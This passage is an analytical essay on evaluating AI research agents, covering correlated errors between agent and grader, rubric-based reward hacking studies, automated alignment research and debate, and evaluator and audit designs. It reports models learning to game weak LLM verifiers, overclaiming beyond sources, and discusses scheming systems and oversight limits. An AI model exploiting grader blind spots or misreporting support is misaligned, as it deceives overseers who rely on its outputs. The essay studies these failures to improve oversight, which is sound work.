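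Suppose the errors are independent at first, so the evaluator rejects 24 of the 30 false claims and passes 6. Training then discourages the kinds of error the evaluator catches and rewards the kinds it misses. If training removes three quarters of the first group and none of the second, the next report will contain 12 false claims, and the same evaluator will miss half of them instead of a fifth. The report is still much better, unless the agent also learns to make more of the errors that pass. The agent may also learn to leave out true claims that the evaluator can't confirm, such as those that depend on a printed book.

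Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this process at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge, called the verifier, decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some training runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Neither verifier browsed the web, and both saw only the question, the answer and the rubric.

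Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models judge the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as incorrect only if all three models rejected it.

| Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

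An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of the medical result. When the weak verifier graded the untrained model's answers, it wrongly credited only about 10 percent of the medical criteria, as judged by the panel's majority vote.

The table probably overstates how much the model learned to exploit the verifier. The verifier can newly credit a criterion because the answer improved or because of a random mistake it didn't make last time. Random mistakes may explain much of the 39 percent at the first measurement, and their share would grow as real improvements became rarer. Stronger evidence of exploitation is that the weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier also lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the strong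 verifier kept improving.

In 36 percent of their mistakes, the verifiers credited a criterion that the answer met only in part. In another 35 percent, the answer merely implied the required point, and in the remaining 29 percent it was on the right topic but made a different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier may therefore give an agent fewer mistakes to exploit but still leave some of each type. GPT-Researcher tends to accept a claim once it finds pages on the same topic, which looks like the third type of mistake. An agent trained against such an evaluator could learn to claim slightly more than its sources support.

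The rubric caused a separate problem. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics for research reports also tend to list things a report should contain, so they could encourage agents to write longer reports with more claims to check.

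Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped closing at about the same time the panel's reward stopped rising. The gap can help developers decide when to end training, but it can't identify false statements the model has already learned to make.

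Nobody knows all of a judge's biases in real training, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used judges with known biases planted in them. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. These judges didn't browse either. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus on medical questions lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

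The model began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On one of the two datasets, it exploited a preference for certain words from step 116, but a preference for self-praise only from step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature that accompanies success, which makes a bias towards that feature easier to discover.

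If that also holds for web research, a preference for well-known websites would be one of the first biases an agent exploited, because answers that cite such sites are usually right. The agent would learn to prefer those sites even when a less prestigious page has the correct figure. Six runs with artificial bonuses are weak evidence for that prediction, but source bias meets the condition better than self-praise does.

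### Tasks, grader and library from one collection

Training a research agent takes millions of searches, which developers have to pay for. On 1 December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released DR Tulu 2, a research agent trained without searching the live web. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that search fees were $17.52, compared with $4,548 for training on the live web, and that each attempt spent an average of 0.8 seconds waiting for searches, compared with 186 seconds.

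*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes how a system called DR-Anything builds training material. The system starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. For each seed, a research agent explores the collection and uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier for grading answers. The system then predicts what an agent would search for when answering the question, downloads suitable web pages once, and adds them to a local library. The agent in training searches only this library. The researchers built three of these training environments, for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature.

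The questions, the verifiers and much of the library therefore have a common origin. Suppose a document in the collection gives a company's revenue as $4.2 billion when the true figure is $2.4 billion. The question-writing agent puts $4.2 billion into the verifier, the agent in training finds the same document, and the verifier rewards it for repeating the mistake. The added web pages might contain the correct figure, but an agent that gave it would lose the reward.

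The first version of DR Tulu linked the grader and agent differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, its rubrics changed during training and incorporated new information from search. This supports better fact-checking than a fixed rubric because the grader can learn facts that nobody anticipated, but false information from a search result could also enter the rubric.

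When its makers tested the new agent on the live web, its accuracy rose from 27.5 percent before training to 38.2 percent after training in simulation, compared with 35.4 percent after training on the live web. Across ten benchmarks, the agent averaged 49.3, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. One of the ten was BrowseComp, whose questions and answers come from OpenAI.

These results are good evidence that the agent learned to search and did not just memorise the quirks of one library. Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker search tool made the agent more persistent and improved its accuracy on the live web, which is encouraging because agents often stop too early.

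Average accuracy doesn't show which errors remain. The agent could answer many more questions correctly and still have learned to trust a single confidently worded document. BrowseComp would reveal that habit only on questions where it led to a wrong answer. Even if there is no gap between simulated and live training, both may have taught the same habit. A benchmark of short answers also doesn't measure false claims in a long report. A more direct test would be to place errors in some training documents, then measure how often the agent repeats them when the live web contains the correction.

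### From shared errors to false confidence

Human oversight of research usually ends in a judgement about a whole body of evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a case in which a mistaken judgement could be catastrophic. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. One leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. The agents' findings would inform an estimate of the probability that the next, more capable system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

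Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They start from the premise that some research tasks have no reliable check. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct. It's hard to write down rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably. Other judgements have no clear criteria, and people also tend to get them wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. In alignment research, scientists can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. They test something related, such as its honesty in an experiment, and have to judge how well the result predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

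The second premise is that the remaining errors gather where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Training on human approval removes only the errors people catch, as in the example of the 24 and the 6. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support this, although their reviewers were LLM judges instead of people. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under test what the experiment is about. More capable agents could use arguments that people can't follow. Reviewers with a lot of work to approve will also read each piece less carefully.

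The errors are also correlated. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they're likely to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases too, and separate studies often depend on the same methods or assumptions. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may appear only when something changes. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, the argument of every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. In web research, a statistical agency's revision of an old figure can invalidate every claim based on it.

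Finally, shared errors can mislead whoever combines the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think the next system is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory may be wrong, the true probability of scheming is much higher.

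Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the system is scheming, and that each paper would give a reassuring result half the time if the system were scheming and every time if it were not. Ten independent reassuring papers would then reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the papers' common theory is wrong, in which case all ten would be reassuring whatever the system was doing. The probability would then fall only to about 9 percent, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

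All ten papers could be accurate about their own results and uncertainties. The mistake is in adding them up, so checking each paper separately would not find it. A research report can have the same fault when it supports a conclusion with five news stories that all copied one press release. An evaluator who checks the report claim by claim could correctly mark every sentence as supported and miss this.

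Treating related evidence as independent can lead to underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If three sources for one claim are each wrong 10 percent of the time, all three will be wrong once in a thousand times if they are independent, but once in ten if two of them copied the third. Assuming independence leads to underconfidence when an argument needs three different claims to be true. If each is 90 percent likely, all three will hold 73 percent of the time if they are independent, but 90 percent of the time if they come from one source that is either right about everything or wrong about everything. An evaluator that reports only the share of correct claims doesn't distinguish these cases.

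The argument applies less strongly to most web research than to alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later work and experience correct the errors that reviewers miss. A company that relies on a faulty market report may lose money and find out why. In alignment, releasing a dangerous system could do the damage before anyone discovers the error. A few uses of web research, such as a briefing before an irreversible medical or military decision, are closer to alignment in this respect.

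### Why debate might not help

The best-known proposals for supervising work that people can't judge directly are meant to break it into parts that people can judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and narrow their disagreement until a human judge has to settle only one small point. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on easier evaluation tasks, use them to help evaluate harder work, and repeat the process.

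Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either method is enough, partly because some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model is to the real system. The proposals assume that one person can answer each small question correctly, but experts may disagree. The researchers accept that breaking up the work is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether the parts are easier.

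Their main doubt is about recombining the parts. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if every step is. In a safety assessment, each part gives only a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another. A judge could rule correctly on each of the ten papers and still combine the rulings wrongly.

A debater could presumably object that all ten papers assume the same theory, and the judge could then weigh that objection like any other. This should work for links between papers that at least one debater notices. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same link, in which case the judge will never hear about it. Even when a debater raises the link, the judge has to decide how much it weakens the evidence, which is again a difficult judgement about probabilities.

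In a debate over the Danish insulation claim, the opposing side could win by tracing all the news stories to one agency. But if both sides used the same search engine and found only the copies, they might argue about the size of the saving and never question whether the 30 percent referred to money.

Reading less evidence makes the links simpler, so an agent could choose a few key papers for people to examine. Bowkis and colleagues note that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. They also suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. A second agent would test these studies by trying to predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. People would have much less to read, but a shared error might remain. If the original papers all had the same mistake, the studies that best predicted their conclusions would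 probably have it too.

### Reasons to think people can keep up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He takes the difficulty of evaluation seriously but thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

Recognising good work can be easier than producing it. If human researchers could ever solve the alignment problem by themselves, they would have to be able to recognise the solution. Carlsmith also asks only that the AI systems match the best human experts, and experts already judge one another's work. But Carlsmith adds that people usually have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to get things right, and may not have the same evidence about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. And AI help has limits. A large team of ordinary online workers probably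 couldn't assess new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small parts and AI systems debated each one.

For web research, this reply is strongest when a claim has an obvious place to check, such as the competition authority's page on its Amazon case. It's much weaker for omissions, claims that something doesn't exist, and sentences that combine several papers. An evaluator also gains little from an easy check if it opens the same mistaken page as the agent.

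Carlsmith's second reason is that experiments can test many results directly. He distinguishes three kinds of work: work that people can judge by a single number; ordinary science, which relies on experiments and predictions; and conceptual work, where people can do little except think and argue. People have been good at judging ordinary science but much worse at judging philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest.

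An evaluator can directly test some parts of a web report by rerunning a calculation, executing code or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But most claims in such reports are about past events, such as what a court decided last month. The evaluator can't check these by experiment and has to find a reliable record. The report's overall conclusion is often closer to conceptual work, since two careful readers can accept every fact and still disagree about what follows. Carlsmith's view on this point is similar to that of Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith describes a safety case as at least partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

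Experiments are more useful for testing the evaluator itself, as with the planted errors in *DeepFact*. But a planted error is usually a sentence altered after the agent wrote it, so the original source contradicts it. If the agent copied an error from the web, at least one page supports it, and the evaluator may find that page. A test with altered sentences could therefore miss errors that the agent and the evaluator share. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, with the experts' verdicts as the answer key. That design would work only in fields where the experts are more reliable than the *DeepFact* students were.

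People can also examine how a system produced its work. Someone who can't judge a textbook on string theory may still trust it after learning who wrote it and how. For AI systems, Carlsmith recommends studying how their behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks people can't, and looking inside the models for signs of deception. An earlier essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, similarly argues for supervising how AI systems do tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, partly because they can learn to game measures of the outcome.

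This reply suits web research well, because software can log every query, every page opened and the point at which the agent stopped. Someone combining the evidence could see from the log that 40 claims in a report depend on a single page, or that the evaluator accepted a claim after opening only the page the agent had cited. They need this information, and the finished report may not contain it. Without a log, it is also hard to diagnose the runs in *DRNoise* that went wrong after the agent had already found contradictory records.

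A record of searches may not show that two pages on different sites have the same origin, and it won't show why two models both preferred a famous website to an obscure one. It also becomes less informative if developers reward agents for searches that look thorough, because an agent could then learn to open the original study and a few dissenting sources without using any of them. The reviewer would have to check whether anything from those pages had affected the report.

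## What makes an evaluator's errors less like the agent's?

Developers can make an evaluator more independent of the agent by changing the evidence it reads, how it checks claims, the model it runs on, or who makes the final decision on its verdicts. The evaluator and the agent can still accept the same false claims after any of these changes, so each change needs its own test.

### Evidence with a separate origin

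An evaluator that searches a different index (stored collection of pages) from the agent's may never see the page that misled the agent. This is plausible because search engines often return different websites for the same query. But the studies that compared search engines counted websites and did not measure false acceptances, so using a separate index is still only a proposal. It could also cause extra false rejections.

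Copying limits what a second index can add. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a program that compared about 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copying was due to wire services, shared ownership or syndication. The true share may be lower, because in a sample labelled with AI help, 82 percent of the linked pairs were real copies and the rest shared only boilerplate. But the program also could not detect stories that other outlets had rewritten.

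An evaluator therefore has to check where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has its grader group the cited sources by where their support for the claim originated, and require at least two origins. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event count as independent, but a newspaper and the press release it paraphrased do not. In the Danish insulation example, the three news stories would count as one source.

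*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a softer rule, from work by Wu, that discounts sources with a common origin using the formula behind Kohli's effective number of judges. At a correlation of 0.8, five copies of one story count as about 1.2 sources. Here too, someone has to supply the correlation.

Checking the original record has better experimental support. In *FinVeriQA*, a check against the original passage flagged about twice as many wrong answers as a check against an altered version, and in *DRNoise*, a requirement to cite two underlying records prevented most of the errors. In both studies, though, the researchers had made sure the records were available. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks, gives some idea of how often originals exist. Among the source records behind its answer key, 61 percent are primary sources and another 24 percent are formal datasets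 or research with published methods. An evaluator that accepted only originals would still reject some true claims, such as those whose original is behind a paywall.

The wording of the queries matters too. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and had ten models search them for answers. In one test, the user named a wrong answer, expressed some doubt and asked the model to check. An evaluator that receives a false claim is in a similar position.

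Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The other six models with usable results lost between 15 and 44 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna was the worst affected. It tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and its searches found evidence for the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often. The search tool matched keywords, so queries with the wrong name were bound to favour documents about that person. A better search engine might reduce the effect.

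Xiao and Yu then told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer before replying. Qwen3-Next opened such evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more of this evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Anyone who adds this instruction to an evaluator should test it on the model they are using.

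Different evidence may also leave the verdicts unchanged. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a small Llama model write three passages for each of 500 claims, one supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced, and used each passage to search for evidence. The supporting and refuting searches shared only about 42 percent of their combined documents, yet the final verdicts barely changed. The model also sometimes refused to write a supporting passage for a claim it believed false, so asking a model to search both sides does not guarantee a balanced search.

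DREAM leaves the claimed value out of its queries, but its published tests did not measure what this contributes. Some checkers include it. One in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) is instructed to search for the claim's own numbers, dates and studies, and to prefer the verdict "real" if it finds a real source that materially supports the claim. This suits the checker's purpose of detecting invented documents, but the checker would confirm any error that the agent had copied from a real website.

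A simpler safeguard is to stop the evaluator from using the report as evidence for the report's own claims. An evaluator made this mistake once in *DeepResearchEval*, and the instructions in *CompareDR* explicitly forbid it.

### A different way of checking

The order in which an evaluator reads its evidence can change the verdict. When Xiao and Yu moved the document supporting the wrong answer to the top of the results, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the relevant documents in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an evaluator should gather all its evidence before judging it together.

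The rule for interpreting a failed search can matter even more. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that check whether a scientific paper's references are real and correctly described, but not whether they support the paper's claims. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, some genuine and others with faults such as an invented paper, a swapped list of authors or the wrong conference.

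Language models with access to databases of papers caught nearly all the faulty references but also flagged many real ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 41 percent of real references without lookups and 48 percent with them. The share flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 13 to 43 percent when it could call a checking tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, although each database lacks many real papers.

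To isolate this rule, the researchers looked up 1,119 references in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and replaced the model's judgement with a program that compared titles. They then applied different rules to the same results. The last two columns below show the published rates applied to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty.

| When to flag a reference | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged | Faults caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
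|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 17 | 714 |
| At least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 8 | 197 |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5 | 48 |
| Absence plus contradiction checks | 82.0% | 5.1% | 16 | 50 |

Requiring all three databases to miss a reference cut the false-positive rate from 72.9 percent to 4.9 percent. This worked because the databases had different gaps. Each missed about a third of the real references on average. If their gaps had been unrelated, all three would have missed at most 3.5 percent, which is not far below the actual 4.9 percent. Databases that had copied their records from one another would have helped much less.

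The strict rule missed three quarters of the faulty references because many of them describe a real paper with some details wrong, so the title still matches. Checking for details that contradict the real paper's record, such as a different list of authors, catches most of these. The last row shows bibtex-updater, which the researchers developed alongside the benchmark's categories. They treat its score as an upper bound, and the tool differs from the methods in the other rows in more than the added checks.

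The tool also did well on 341 ChatGPT-written references that other researchers had checked by hand. It flagged 92.9 percent of the faulty ones and 7.6 percent of the real ones, but caught only 3 of the 12 with the wrong authors.

bibtex-updater runs without a language model, so it costs almost nothing per reference. Checking 1,000 references cost an estimated $1.55 with GPT-5.1 alone and $5.61 when it could query the databases. A combined system let the tool settle 882 of the 1,119 references and sent only the other 237 to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 as that model, it caught 99 percent of the faults and flagged fewer than 4 percent of the real references.

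These results support the rule in *LLMpedia* that a search that finds nothing does not refute a claim. A browsing evaluator should also record when a search fails for technical reasons. A fourth database, Semantic Scholar, rejected the researchers' access key throughout the test, and a checker that treated those errors as "no record found" would have flagged real papers.

Those rules mainly prevent false rejections. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepVerifier, which was built for research agents and is meant to prevent false acceptances. To find out how agents usually fail, two annotators compared failed runs with human solutions, listed 555 errors and sorted them into 13 types. Most were errors in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. Faulty reasoning was the next most common problem.

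DeepVerifier first summarises which sources the agent visited and what it took from each. It compares this summary with the list of failures, picks out suspicious steps and writes at most three questions about them, such as whether a claim really appears in a given source. A second agent searches for the answers, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

The researchers compared this with two simpler versions on web questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. The research agent and every version of the evaluator used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so only the procedure changed. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong. The last column uses the earlier formula for φ.

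| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | Correlation with the agent's errors (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no searching | 36 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Searching agent, no targeted questions | 22 | 3 | 0.51 |
| DeepVerifier | 12 | 10 | 0.09 |

This is good evidence that a new procedure can make an evaluator's errors less like the agent's without a new model. Part of the change is that DeepVerifier rejected answers more readily, since it rejected more of the correct answers than the plain searching agent did and judged only three more answers correctly overall. But Wan and colleagues also saw the two work differently. Without targeted questions, the searching agent tended to solve the whole task again and was open to the same reasoning errors as the original agent.

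The research agent could also try again each time DeepVerifier rejected its answer. On the full GAIA set, the agent's accuracy rose from about 52 to 60 percent by the fourth round and ended at 59. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5 to 10 percent and ended at 9. Accuracy fell slightly at the end because DeepVerifier kept rejecting some correct answers after the agent had fixed most of the errors it could.

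It is less clear whether a list of known failures helps with unknown ones. The failures came from one agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main tests used the same agent and model on different questions. These tests show that the list works for new questions, but not that it works for new kinds of failure. The comparison in the table removed the list and the targeted questions together, so it can't show how much the list contributed.

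Broad categories will cover many new errors. In the Danish example, an item about reliance on second-hand sources would send the evaluator to the trial's own paper. But if nothing in the agent's record matches the list, DeepVerifier is instructed to report that it found no potential errors. Developers could test this weakness by removing one category and counting how many failures of that type the evaluator still catches.

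Another approach, which needs no list, is to look for evidence that the agent found but didn't use. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers estimate that a separate judge reading the unused evidence could catch most of these failures, but they did not build one. Such a judge would need no further searches, but it could not catch an error that nothing in the record contradicts.

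### A different model, or a look inside it

The easiest remedy is to give the evaluator a different model from the agent's, although panels of models from different companies still share many mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines whether two models share fewer errors when researchers read their internal states instead of their answers. The 15 open-weight models, from five families, judged fixed claims without searching the web, so the results are about shared judgement, not shared sources.

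False agreement is the share of false claims that two models both accept. Measuring it normally requires an answer key, but pairs of claims in which exactly one is true can reveal part of it without one. For example, a model that separately accepts the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

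Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "larger" and "smaller", and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim. These six contradictions show that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6 percent of pairs, but they don't reveal the other four errors. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is consistent, and nobody can tell whether it is right without knowing the answer.

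In the experiments, contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check requires one extra verdict per claim and pairs in which exactly one claim is true. "Bills fell by 30 percent" and "bills fell by 18 percent" would not qualify, because both could be false.

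The method would probably miss the errors that matter most for browsing evaluators. If two evaluators find the same false news story saying that heating bills fell by 30 percent, both will accept that claim and reject its negation, so their answers will be consistent but wrong.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared each model's answers with its probe's predictions, with both set to accept the same share of claims so that neither would look better just by being stricter.

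| Share of false claims that both accept | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes reduced false agreement almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25). The comparison also favoured the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without such training.

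Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher between families than within them. The rate of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer will learn more by testing the actual pair than by checking which companies made the models.

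Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to take the claims that both probes had accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim above a true one, which is 50 percent for guessing. The detector scored 82 percent on new claims from the datasets it was trained on, but only 64 to 66 percent on datasets it had not seen.

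The fall reduces how many errors a reviewer would catch. On one set of simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of the detector's ranking found 78 percent of the shared errors when the detector had trained on that set, and 38 percent when it hadn't. On TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, 40 percent of the top-ranked claims were false, compared with 36 percent of claims picked at random. In some tests the detector did worse than guessing.

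The detector performed just as well using one model's internal activity as it did using both models', and a probe trained only to recognise true claims did better. A more accurate truth probe therefore looks more promising than a special detector for shared errors. Both need access to a model's internals, which outside users of closed models don't have.

### An answer key that neither system wrote

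When the evaluator and the agent make the same error, only a check from outside both systems can catch it. Checking every claim this way is too expensive, but checking a sample is enough to estimate how often the evaluator fails.

Let s be the share of true claims that an evaluator accepts, α the share of false claims it accepts (its false acceptance rate) and q the share of all claims it accepts. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out, the true share of correct claims is then

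θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) both estimate s and α from claims that already have reliable labels. The correction works well only if s and α are far apart. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 accepted about 88 percent of supported claims and 23 percent of unsupported ones, so a two-point error in q shifts the estimate by about three points. The same error shifts the estimate by about 11 points for the evaluator in the earlier example whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the agent's.

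People can estimate α with planted-error claims like those in *DeepFact*, by counting how many of the false ones the evaluator accepts.

They can also audit real verdicts, but they have to sample both accepted and rejected claims to calculate what share of false claims the evaluator accepts. In the same example, auditors who checked just the accepted claims would find that only 8 percent were false, although the evaluator accepts about two thirds of all false claims.

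They should also choose the claims at random within each group. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which statistical tests on judge scores produced many false findings when the human-labelled items were not a random sample. Auditors should give their own verdict before they see the evaluator's reasoning. In Audit-then-Score, experts read that reasoning to improve the labels, but here it could lead them to repeat the evaluator's mistake.

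Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into conference papers to test AI reviewers. Human readers checked 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34 percent did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, so an evaluator could react to the awkward fit instead of the false content. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt wrong information more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible, so a test that plants arbitrary wrong values can miss the most dangerous errors.

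Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. In *HALLMARK*, 79 percent of the faulty references from real papers had more than one fault, compared with 13 percent of the references that the researchers altered by simple edits. The tool bibtex-updater caught every reference with more than one fault but only 75 percent of those with one. A false acceptance rate measured on planted errors could therefore be too high or too low.

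Copied errors are the hardest to imitate because a real page supports them. Test designers could collect claims that news outlets or journals have since corrected, while copies of the original mistake are still online. The DREAM test is a small example of this design, with 15 pairs that each have a page supporting the false claim.

Testing an evaluator on more claims also makes a wrong decision about it less likely. Suppose a law firm would use an evaluator that accepts 5 percent of false claims but not one that accepts 10 percent. Given 100 planted false claims, the first would accept about 5 and the second about 10. If the firm rejects any evaluator that accepts eight or more, it will wrongly reject the 5 percent evaluator 13 percent of the time and wrongly approve the 10 percent one 21 percent of the time. With 300 planted claims and rejection at 22 or more, each error rate falls to about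 5 percent.

*DeepFact*'s 120 planted false claims would be too few to measure precisely how often an evaluator accepts false claims. If an evaluator accepted six of them, its measured rate would be 5 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

If 5 percent of the claims in ordinary reports are false, experts would have to check about 6,000 claims to find 300 natural errors. Estimating whether 5 or 10 percent of *accepted* claims are false would be much cheaper, because experts would only need to check 300 of them, chosen at random. At an hour per claim and the $30 an hour that *DeepFact* paid its experts, that would cost about $9,000.

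Those 300 claims should come from many different reports, because claims in one report tend to be right or wrong together. If auditors take ten claims from each report and the correlation within a report is 0.1, they will need about 570 claims to get the same precision.
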